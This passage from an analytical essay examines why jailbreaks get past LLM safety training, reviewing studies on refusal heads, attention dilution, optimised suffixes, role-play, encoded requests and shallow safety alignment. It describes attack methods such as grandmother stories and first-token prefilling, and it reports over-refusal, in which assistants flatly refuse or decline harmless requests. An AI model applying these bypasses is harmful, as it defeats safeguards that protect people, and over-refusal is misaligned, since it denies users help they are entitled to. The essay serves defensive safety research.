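The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. By the formula above, a score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In their training, at least, the penalty in the objective did little to preserve habits from pretraining. Those habits more likely survived because reinforcement learning began from weights that already encoded them and didn't move the model very far.

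Bai and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their safety training. Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal was easy to learn and earned a very good harmlessness score. Because the workers had picked out the worse replies, the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The team hoped eventually to train something closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it.

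In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the same comparisons to train 54 small reward models (also called preference models), some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. On easy pairs of replies to everyday instructions, the harmlessness-only models picked the better reply about 18% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The helpfulness-only models picked it 87% of the time and the mixed models 88%. Joint training therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these pairs, but it did on harder and more adversarial tests.

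Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active for each objective, and nearly half were the same for both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed model shifted its judgments one way, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model shifted them the other way. This is direct evidence that the two objectives can compete for the same neurons. But it comes from small models that score replies rather than write them, and Bai and colleagues found that the trade-off is worst in small models.

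### Rewarding safe partial answers

If a model must choose between a full answer and a flat refusal, then every borderline request is a contest between helpfulness and safety. Developers have been trying to give it something better to do. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader scores a reply for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

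r = h × s

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, but also by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

Some invented scores show why it matters that the reward is a product rather than, say, a sum.

| Reply | h | s | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Full dangerous answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
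| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 |

When the helpfulness and safety scores are added, the dangerous answer almost ties with the flat refusal, because its high helpfulness score makes up for its lack of safety. When they are multiplied, the dangerous answer scores zero, however helpful it is. The flat refusal also scores very little, so the model does best by finding something safe to offer. The last row shows that a trade-off remains, because a minor violation can still raise the reward if it adds enough helpfulness. How often that happens depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes the violation.

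Yuan and colleagues were responding to a weakness that seems much like a framing effect. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals, twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. It fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Refusal training had taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent, which depended on the wording. When GPT-5 was given the engineering version, it withheld the details and offered safety standards and other help instead.

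The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored over a point higher for usefulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its reply more helpful 53% of the time, and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful 30% of the time.

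This suggests that a good part of the conflict came from how developers had posed the choice. It doesn't show that the new training withstands jailbreaks such as sad stories or role-play, because the prompts were sampled from ordinary ChatGPT traffic and the developer ran the tests. The model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than before.

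*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but aims to make it more constructive by changing the model's internal states as it replies.

### What competes during a reply

An obvious objection is that objectives belong to training, which ends before the user types anything, so it is unclear what is competing when the model responds.

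A supporter can answer that the components training leaves behind still push the reply in different directions. Suppose that everything favouring refusal at the answer-start position adds up to R, and everything favouring compliance adds up to C. If the model must do one or the other, then

log-odds of refusal = R − C

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(R − C))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 5 and C is 2 for a plain request. The log-odds are 3, and the model refuses 95% of the time. A framing then adds 3.5 to C. The log-odds fall to −0.5, and the model refuses only 38% of the time, even though R is still 5. If the log-odds had started at 8, the same framing would lower them to 4.5, and the model would still refuse 99% of the time. This would help explain why framing effects showed up in the drug study, which used borderline requests.

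The log-odds would also be −0.5 if the framing had left C alone and reduced R from 5 to 1.5. In that case, the framing would have removed most of the safety signal rather than outweighed it. We can't tell these two cases apart from the replies alone, so a supporter of this account has to find R and C inside a model.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tried to do this with individual attention heads. They studied a jailbreak that depends on the position of a short phrase inviting the model to continue. When the phrase is inside the user's message, the model usually refuses the harmful request. When it comes just after the marker that ends the user's message, the model complies much more often. The words are the same, but in the later position they look like the start of the model's own reply. (Ordinary chat products don't let users write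 there.)

To find heads that behaved differently in the two versions, the researchers copied one head's output at a time from the jailbreak run into the refusing run and measured how much this changed the model's predictions. Only a few heads had much effect. They then switched off each of the top ten in turn while running the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

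Finally, they multiplied the output of selected heads by five. The table shows the jailbreak's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on three standard sets of harmful requests.

| Test set | Unaltered model | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

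These effects are large for three heads in a model with 1,024. Deng and colleagues also built a defence that strengthens the safety heads and subtracts the influence of the continuation heads at every token. It reduced the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 53%, so the result depends on which heads are chosen.

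This is the best available answer to the objection because it identifies parts of a model that push in opposite directions during a reply. But Deng and colleagues tested only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters and well behind current ones. They cut replies off after 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so they couldn't see whether the model would have changed course later. They also didn't test role-play, and leave open whether the same heads compete there.

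The labels are also somewhat doubtful. Deng and colleagues called a head a safety head if the attack worked better without it, so it isn't very surprising that the attack works worse when the head is strengthened. The result wasn't guaranteed, since multiplying a head's output by five could have broken the model. But neither test shows that a "continuation head" specifically helps the model continue text. A head that carried the topic of the request to the end of the prompt would also be necessary for a harmful answer, so it would get the same label. To justify the name, the researchers would have to show that these heads also make a model more likely to continue harmless text.

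The safety heads seem to help Llama recognise harm and help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, act on it. Deng and colleagues asked each model to judge whether requests were harmful, using a format in which a harmful request called for an accepting answer. Switching off the safety heads in Llama reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. Switching them off in Qwen made no difference, but amplifying them made the model refuse requests instead of judging them. If a jailbreak weakens the heads in Llama, the model may have less of a safety signal to begin with, and "competition" would be a misleading word for what happened.

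Continuation is easier to see in a 2025 case, in which researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took in answering a disguised request about making a bomb. The user's message didn't contain the word "bomb", so the model had to assemble it. It did this without detecting that the request as a whole was harmful, and began to comply. Features (patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning) linked to recipes contributed, apparently because the request was phrased like an ordinary how-to question. Even after the model had written the word, features that favour grammatical and coherent continuation helped to keep the sentence going. The model refused only when it started a new sentence.

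The model failed twice in that reply, and only the second failure involves a conflict. It began to answer because it hadn't put the request together, which is closer to mismatched generalization. It kept going partly because finishing the sentence competed with breaking off to refuse. This fits the argument by Wei and colleagues about opening phrases very well, but it has nothing to do with kindness to the user, and it delayed the refusal by only about a sentence. This doesn't fully explain why a model playing a grandmother recites a whole procedure. The researchers warn that jailbreaks are diverse and that the mechanism of one may not apply to another.

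*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, examined five models under seven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks generally strengthened components that support an agreeable reply and suppressed components that produce a refusal. In the toy model, this means C goes up and R goes down. The objective-conflict account explains the rise in C, but the fall in R could have other causes, including those that rival accounts propose.

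A more theoretical argument tries to show that some conflict is built into any model that is both safe and useful. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat the prompt as a list of numbers that one can change slightly. Let g be the direction of change that most affects whether the model refuses. They split it into two parts:

g = part that also changes how the model reads the harm + part that does not

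If the second part isn't zero, a small step along it makes a refusal less likely while the model still represents the request as equally harmful. Chen and colleagues prove that the second part is a sum of contributions from different operations in the network. Some of these contributions vanish only under special conditions, so to remove the second part completely, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel them. The same layers must also keep producing good answers to harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

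The trade-off holds only under an assumption about how a model represents harm. It also concerns tiny continuous changes, whereas a user can only swap whole words, so a direction that exists in theory may not correspond to any sentence, let alone a full prompt like the grandmother story. Still, the argument gives "conflict" a precise meaning that doesn't depend on a model having goals.

### Prediction or label

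Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is a harder test of the objective-conflict account than explaining afterward that helpfulness won.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, use the objective-conflict account mainly as a label. They sort known attacks into competing objectives, mismatched generalization, lack of robustness, and a mixed group for attacks that combine them. They place competing objectives where replies are both helpful and harmful. This definition covers requests that models refuse as well as those they grant, because a working napalm recipe is always helpful to the person who asked for it. Their example of competing objectives is a harmful request disguised as an educational question, but that attack could equally be explained by safety training that included too few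 requests of that kind.

The labels may not match real differences inside the model either. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from a model's internal states under one class of jailbreak and used it to make other, quite different classes less effective. This suggests that many jailbreaks share a mechanism. If so, sorting them by the training failure they exploit may reflect how they were written more than why they work.

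Wei and colleagues used their two hypotheses to design new prompts, some of which beat the popular jailbreaks of the time. On 317 requests that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, the best combinations of techniques succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude v1.3. But these combinations mixed techniques based on competing objectives with others based on mismatched generalization, so their success doesn't confirm either hypothesis separately. The single-technique comparisons with the greeting and the inverted rules are more specific but much smaller. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights, so they claimed only indirect confirmation.

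The account is weakest at predicting differences between models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained for helpfulness and safety in 2023, yet the same role-play prompt usually worked on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. The account has the same difficulty with Jordan's more recent tests, in which one persuasion tactic raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. One can always explain such results afterwards by saying that safety training was stronger in one model than in another. Predicting them would require measuring the strength of the competing objectives separately, and a refusal rate shows only the balance between them.

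Researchers with access to a model's internal states could measure its refusal and compliance signals on plain requests, then measure how much a given story adds to each. They could then predict, before generating any replies, which refused requests the model will answer once the story is added. If competition is the right explanation, most of the change should be in the compliance signal, and the refusal signal should still be largely intact when the model complies. If the refusal signal has mostly vanished, the two objectives weren't competing in that reply, though they may have competed in training.

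## The attention account: the framing draws attention from what should trigger refusal

According to the attention account, a framing story takes a larger share of the model's attention and leaves less for the request. Too little information from the words that should cause a refusal then reaches the position where the answer starts. The refusal signal can therefore be missing there without helpfulness having to outweigh it.

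### Less attention to what?

The claim that a model attends to the story more than to the rule can mean that it attends less to the harmful request, or that it attends less to a written safety instruction, such as a ban on song lyrics in the system prompt. Only the first meaning can explain how a story prevents a safety refusal, because such refusals don't depend on a written rule.

The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence that attention to a system prompt fades over a long chat would help little in explaining the napalm case, because the request arrives in the same message as the story.

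The obvious problem with the claim about the request is that the model has to attend at least partly to the request to answer it. A model can overlook a ban on lyrics and still read the request for lyrics. In the napalm case, though, the words that should trigger refusal, such as "napalm", are the same words the model needs in order to answer.

A supporter could reasonably reply that different heads use the same word for different purposes, so the heads that contribute to a refusal might stop attending to the request while others still attend to it. Also, the model chooses only its first token at the answer-start position, and each later token can attend to the whole prompt again and pick up the topic. Ben-Tov and colleagues cite evidence that current safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has started to comply may therefore continue even when later tokens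 attend strongly to the request.

### Dilution and competition

An unchanged instruction can lose attention simply because the prompt gets longer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and 20 of them form an instruction, either a request or a written rule. If an attention head gives every token the same score, the instruction gets 20% of the attention. Adding a 300-token story whose tokens also get that score reduces the instruction's share to 20/400, or 5%.

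Heads don't usually score all tokens equally, so suppose that each instruction token scores higher than the rest by some gap g. With m other tokens,

instruction's share = 20 × e^g / (20 × e^g + m)

| Gap in score | Share before the story (m = 80) | Share after the story (m = 380) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 83% | 51% |
| 6 | 99% | 96% |

If an attention head scores the instruction far enough above other tokens, adding 300 low-scoring tokens barely reduces its attention to the instruction. Length therefore causes a serious loss of attention only in heads that score the instruction only slightly higher than other tokens.

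A story can draw more attention away from the instruction if some of its words also score highly. In the head with a gap of 3, adding only 20 story tokens that each score 4 more than the background cuts the instruction's share from 83% to 26%, a much bigger drop than the 300 neutral tokens caused. In real models, too, the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), which studies how models find facts in long documents, attributes most of the loss that grows with length to competing content.

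Dilution also occurs in guard models, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the share of attention that a short unsafe passage receives from the position where a guard model makes its decision. That share shrank as the surrounding text grew. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage through the longer text, its share was higher at about 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so the proportion of unsafe text mattered rather than length itself. But a grandmother story is a few hundred words at most, so it would dilute attention much less.

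Separate evidence supports the claim about written instructions. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) ran models on pairs of different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the internal states remained as the text went on. If attention were uniform, a fixed prompt's share of it would shrink in proportion to 1/t after t further tokens. In the trained models, beyond the first layers, the measured difference shrank more slowly, roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, so it fell by about a third each time the text doubled in length.

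Xiang connects this to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models drift away from their system prompts within a few rounds of dialogue and attributed the drift to attention decay. That is a plausible explanation for a rule that wears off in a long conversation, but it fits less well when one short message overrides the rule at once. It also applies to anything at the start of the prompt, whether a ban on lyrics or a request to write in French, so it doesn't explain why safety rules would be especially fragile.

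### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, turned the claim about requests into a measurement. For each head, they added up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the tokens of the harmful request. They then defined

attention rate = (that total with the jailbreak text present) / (that total for the request without it)

A rate of 1 means that the added text took nothing from the request, and a rate of 0.5 means that it took half.

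They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They first tested optimised suffixes, using a program to improve a suffix fixed at 60 tokens over 2,000 steps. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over those steps. The other three models showed the same pattern.

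Hu and colleagues then tried two attacks that work differently. AutoDAN evolves readable text around the request, and many-shot jailbreaking precedes it with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Neither attack gives a clear progression from failed prompts to successful ones, so the researchers took finished prompts and replaced a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the tokens around the request with the letter "x". The more of the attack they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

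Any added text can lower this rate, even if it has no effect on refusals. In the dilution example, the harmless 300-token story gives the equal-scoring head a rate of 5%/20%, or 0.25, which is lower than Gemma's median under attack. A low rate alone is therefore not evidence of a jailbreak. The fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is more informative because the suffix was 60 tokens long throughout. Adding text could explain the drop from 1 to 0.8, but the further drop to 0.3 must come from which tokens the suffix contained. Masking with "x" also keeps the number of tokens roughly constant.

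However, a row of x's is a weak baseline. Almost any meaningful sentence might draw more attention than the x's, or than the filler from which a suffix search usually starts. The right comparison would be with ordinary text of the same length that doesn't produce compliance. For a sad story, that might be an equally long anecdote about a bus timetable.

The median over all heads is also a crude measure, since most heads probably have little to do with refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had earlier looked at the heads that do, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of 13 open chat models, they found a refusal direction by subtracting the average internal state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added it instead, the models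 refused harmless requests; one, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues then took the eight heads that write most strongly to this direction. When they added an optimised suffix, these heads moved their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. They used a random suffix as the control. They call this part of their work preliminary, but it removes one worry about the median, because the attention that moved belonged to heads that help to produce refusals.

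### Sharpening the weights

If lost attention causes jailbreaks, restoring it should prevent them. Hu and colleagues proposed a defence called attention sharpening. It divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, while keeping the total attention on the prompt, A, the same:

new weight on token i = A × exp(sᵢ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T))

They tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken each model, so the attack success rate without the defence was 100%. For ordinary requests, they measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

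| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Sharpening halved the success rate and lowered quality by 2.4 points, which is a decent result, though an existing defence called Token Highlighter did about as well with less loss of quality. Testing only prompts that had already succeeded may exaggerate the benefit, since the models' output is partly random and some of these attacks might have failed on a second try anyway. But new suffix searches against the sharpened models succeeded 23% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 42% without sharpening, so the defence does seem to have some effect.

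It is less clear that sharpening works by restoring attention to the request. Dividing scores by a T below 1 widens every gap, whichever token scores higher. For the head with a gap of 3 and the 300-token neutral story, T = 0.5 widens the gap to 6 and raises the instruction's share from 51% to 96%. With the 20 high-scoring story tokens instead, the same sharpening lowers the instruction's share from 26% to 12%, because those tokens already scored higher than the instruction. The second case looks more like a jailbreak as the attention account describes it.

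Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening could lower the attack success rate in two ways. The model may detect the harm and refuse because its attention is concentrated on the request. Sharpening could also concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, leaving too little on the request for the model to give a useful harmful answer, which also counts as a failed attack. A lower success rate therefore doesn't confirm that the jailbreak worked by drawing attention away from the request.

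### Measuring what attention delivers

Because attention weights can mislead, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention output. For a group of tokens, such as the suffix, they added up everything that the group contributes to the last answer-start token in a given layer, across all the heads. They then compared this contribution with the layer's total attention output:

dominance score = (group's contribution · total output) / (total output · total output)

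The dot product measures only the part of the contribution that lies along the direction of the total. The tokens' scores add up to 1, but a group whose contribution points in the opposite direction to the total gets a negative score.

In the three-token example from the account of how models refuse, the total output was (0.868, 0.090). "Grandmother" contributed (0.133, 0) and "keys" contributed (0.735, 0). Their dominance scores are about 0.15 and 0.84, so "keys" ranks higher even though "grandmother" has the larger attention weight.

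The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with checks on small models from Alibaba and Meta. In the knockout test, cutting the route from the suffix to the answer-start tokens made nearly all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks fail. Cutting other routes from the suffix, such as the one to the opening words of the reply, caused only occasional failures.

The suffix does more than get the model to open with a word like "Sure" and then continue fluently, which is how Wei and colleagues explain their own agreeing openings. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an agreeing opening into the reply themselves and cut the same route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

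The patching test used 300 pairs of attacks, each made up of a failed and a successful attack on the same harmful request. Most of the failed attacks succeeded when their attention output was replaced with that of their successful partners. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply raised the success rate slightly. Together, the two tests are strong causal evidence that optimised suffixes work through the information attention carries to the answer-start tokens.

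These tests don't show whether the suffixes deliver an unusual amount. For that, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix, all about 20 tokens long, on 30 harmful requests:

- random words or characters
- irrelevant facts
- instructions about style
- forceful demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting
- forceful demands for agreement and cooperation, which are a hand-written jailbreak
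- optimised suffixes

Several of these suffixes are ordinary, meaningful text, so they allow a comparison that a row of x's can't. In the upper half of the model's layers, the optimised suffixes dominated more than 1.5 times as strongly as the other kinds, including the hand-written jailbreak. Successful ones also heavily suppressed the request's contribution. In one example, the influence of a request about bomb-making started to fade after the seventh layer and had practically disappeared by the upper layers.

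Across 350 suffixes, those with stronger dominance in layer 20 tended to unlock a larger share of harmful requests (correlation 0.55). The relationship persisted when the researchers looked only at attacks that the model had refused. Dominance can therefore vary a good deal among suffixes even when the model refuses each time, so high dominance makes a jailbreak more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

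Ben-Tov and colleagues also built a defence on this finding. It ranks the contributions from the user's message to the answer-start tokens by attention weight, and cuts the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It does this without identifying which words belong to a suffix. On prompts chosen so that 60% of the attacks worked, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on ordinary tasks dropped by about two points or less.

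This defence weakens the highest attention weights, whereas sharpening strengthens them, yet both protect Llama-3.1-8B against optimised suffixes. If the highest weights under attack point to the suffix, weakening them makes sense, and sharpening should make matters worse unless it works by garbling the attack. The two results don't contradict each other, because the defences act at different positions and the researchers tested them on different prompts, but they make me more doubtful that sharpening restores attention to the request.

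### From suffixes to stories

An emotional story differs from an optimised suffix in almost every way that could matter here. The story is ordinary prose written by a person, like much of the model's training data, whereas the suffix is produced by a program that optimises it for effectiveness and is usually gibberish. Ben-Tov and colleagues mention the grandmother prompt only as an example of the readable jailbreaks they didn't study, and they leave other types of attack to future work.

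The forceful demand for cooperation was the only hand-written jailbreak they measured, and it dominated less than the optimised suffixes, although they describe such prompts elsewhere as strong hijackers too. This hints that a story might work through the same mechanism in a milder form. But a story might also succeed without any unusual dominance, in which case the attention account would explain the optimised suffixes but not stories like the grandmother prompt.

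The text around a request can also weaken a refusal without taking attention from the request. In the three-token example, suppose the content that the head reads from "grandmother" changes from (0.2, 0) to (−1, 0) while every attention weight stays the same. "Keys" still contributes 0.735 towards refusal, but "grandmother" now contributes −0.665, so the total refusal signal falls from 0.868 to 0.070.

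Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found something like this in two Llama models. They collected cases where a model refused a plain request but granted it under attack. The attacks included AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises readable prompts. Certain attention heads in the early layers pushed towards refusal on the plain requests, but much less under attack. Yin and colleagues traced the difference to individual tokens and found that the attack text contributed negatively to this push. Interfering with eight of these heads raised harmful compliance on plain requests from 0% to over 95%.

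This explanation still relies on attention, since the negative contributions arrive through attention heads. But the story itself would weigh against refusal, instead of drawing the model's attention away from the request. That is closer to the competition in the objective-conflict account than to the popular idea that the model is distracted, and attention weights alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

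Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the closest test on role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They placed harmful requests inside four professional scenarios, such as a military briefing or a historical case study, and paired each with a harmless request of the same form. They measured the gap between the model's internal states for the two requests, divided by the gap without role-play. When role-play reversed a refusal, this ratio was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the answer-start position. When the model refused despite the role-play, the ratio at the answer-start position was 0.26 to 0.30.

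The attention account predicts that information will be present at the request and mostly missing where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues say they haven't identified how the loss happens. The two positions also differ by design. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so instructions that come after the request can't affect its words, while the position where the answer begins receives the whole prompt.

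In Llama-3.1-8B, they also replaced the outputs of selected heads at the position where the answer starts with the outputs from the same prompt without its scenario. Changing three heads in one layer reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, while changing random heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap, which put head outputs from prompts with a scenario into prompts without one, raised compliance by only 20.5 points. These heads evidently carry much of the scenario's influence, but not all of it.

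The results differed for the closing part of the role-play prompts, which set out the task and the rules for the answer. Replacing three attention heads gave a reduction of 29.5 points, but the largest reduction, 33.3 points, came from replacing the output of a feed-forward layer, which doesn't move information between tokens. An account based only on attention would therefore leave much of the effect unexplained.

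Simple dilution also doesn't easily explain how the parts combined. Each addition to a prompt reduces the request's share of attention by less than the one before, so a scenario should have less effect when other text is already there. In these experiments, the scenario and the closing instructions each had more effect when the other was present. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average across four models. This isn't decisive, since a model can still refuse after one loss of signal and comply after the next, but it suggests that the combined content of the parts matters more than their length.

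Swapping a head's output replaces both its attention weights and the content it reads, so even the 56-point result doesn't show that attention moved away from the request. None of the four scenarios involved grief, either. To test the attention account on the grandmother prompt, researchers would need to place the same request in a sad story, a cheerful one and a dull one, all of equal length, and measure how much the request contributes to the heads that feed refusal. If the account is right, that contribution should shrink most in the versions that get an answer, and restoring it alone should bring the refusal back.

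If a positive result showed that a bedtime story draws those heads away from the word "napalm", we would still need to explain why training left them susceptible. The model may have learned to follow a user's fiction closely, in which case the conflict between helpfulness and safety objectives would still be part of the explanation. Or its safety training may have included too few dangerous requests framed as bedtime stories.

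## Explanations without a conflict: gaps in safety training and adopted personas

If a model grants a request because its safety training included too few dangerous requests framed as bedtime stories, helpfulness hasn't overridden a refusal. The refusal signal R never rises, so an ordinary compliance signal C is enough. Two other explanations also involve no conflict. In one, safety training changes only the first few words of a reply, so anything that gets the model past those words also gets the rest of the answer. In the other, refusing is a trait of the character the model normally plays, and a story can get it to play a different character.

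### Requests that safety training never covered

Wei and colleagues proposed the training-gap account in 2023 alongside competing objectives, and called it mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that it hasn't been taught to use safely. Their clearest example was a harmful request written in a standard computer encoding, which turns ordinary text into what looks like random letters and digits. Large models of the time had learned during pretraining to follow instructions written in this encoding. Their safety training probably included no encoded requests, and models that refused the plain request answered the encoded one.

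Competition explains this poorly, because an encoding gives the model no extra reason to help. The training-gap account also explains why the weakness can appear as models improve, since a larger model can answer encoded requests that a smaller one can't read. Wei and colleagues therefore expected that scaling up could make mismatched generalization worse, unless developers extended safety training to cover the model's new abilities.

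The two hypotheses also predict different side effects from a fix. If the only problem is that safety training missed a format, adding refusals in that format should fix it without making the model less helpful. If two objectives compete, strengthening refusals should have a side effect, such as making the model refuse harmless requests in the same format. Claude v1.3 seemed to show this effect in 2023 when it refused a harmless request made within a role-play, although an unbalanced set of safety examples could have caused the same refusal.

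Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combining familiar attack techniques can also expose a training gap. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had trained to follow an instruction hierarchy and reason about safety before answering. Their attack combined a comparison of good and bad answers presented as teaching material, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. They wrote 70 prompts, ten for each of seven kinds of harm, including phishing and weapons.

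| Ingredients | Kinds of harm with a success | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Comparison and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

Every rate is a multiple of one seventh, so the researchers seem to have counted kinds of harm rather than prompts. The headline rise from 14.3% to 71.4% would then mean a rise from one success in seven to five in seven. If those six successes were spread at random across the fourteen trials, the full combination would get at least five of them about 5% of the time. Adding the expert role to the other two ingredients also didn't raise the rate, and the comparison doesn't include the role or the self-rating on its own.

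Shida and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combination. They also say that doing several tasks at once uses up the "cognitive resources" needed for a safety judgment. The first explanation concerns the training data, the second the model's capacity while it answers, and the study measures neither directly.

Competition could produce much the same pattern by addition. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 3 and each of two ingredients lowers them by 2. The model then answers the plain request 5% of the time, a request with either ingredient 27% of the time, and a request with both 73% of the time. The second ingredient appears to raise the answer rate about twice as much as the first, even though the two don't interact and the training has no gap.

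### Is a grandmother story unfamiliar?

A grandmother story is probably familiar to the model, because pretraining data is full of stories, grandmothers and grief, and people often ask chatbots for fiction. The request is also in plain words, unlike an encoded one, and most of the harm signal that Chowdhury and colleagues measured at those words remained during role-play.

Safety training may still lack examples that combine a dangerous request with bereavement and role-play. The 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues collected can form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so developers can't write examples for every combination. But a model that has generalized correctly from its training doesn't need an example of each, and most new combinations presumably don't make it comply with dangerous requests. Calling a prompt unfamiliar after it has worked explains little without a measure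 of how much it differs from the training data.

Peláez-González and colleagues reserve "mismatched generalization" for regions of the pretraining data that safety training doesn't reach, and use "lack of robustness" for kinds of harmful request that it covers with too few examples. The grandmother prompt fits the second description better, at least since it became famous and developers had reason to train against it.

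Companies rarely publish their safety data, which makes the claim hard to check on commercial models. Researchers could train several copies of an open model that differ only in how many harmful bedtime stories the safety data contains. If coverage is the problem, adding them should improve refusals most on requests for new harmful bedtime stories, less on other fiction and hardly at all on unrelated framings, without making harmless stories worse.

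### A refusal a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) looks for the gap in safety training within the reply instead of across types of prompt. The researchers studied the base and safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

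To measure the effect of such an opening, the researchers began the base models' replies with one. The most effective wording reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. A base model has already learned from pretraining that text that begins with an apology for not helping seldom goes on to help.

Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening. The probability of a particular harmful reply is

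P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given its first token)

If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability falls from 45% to less than 0.1%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But anyone who can supply the first token still gets the rest 90% of the time.

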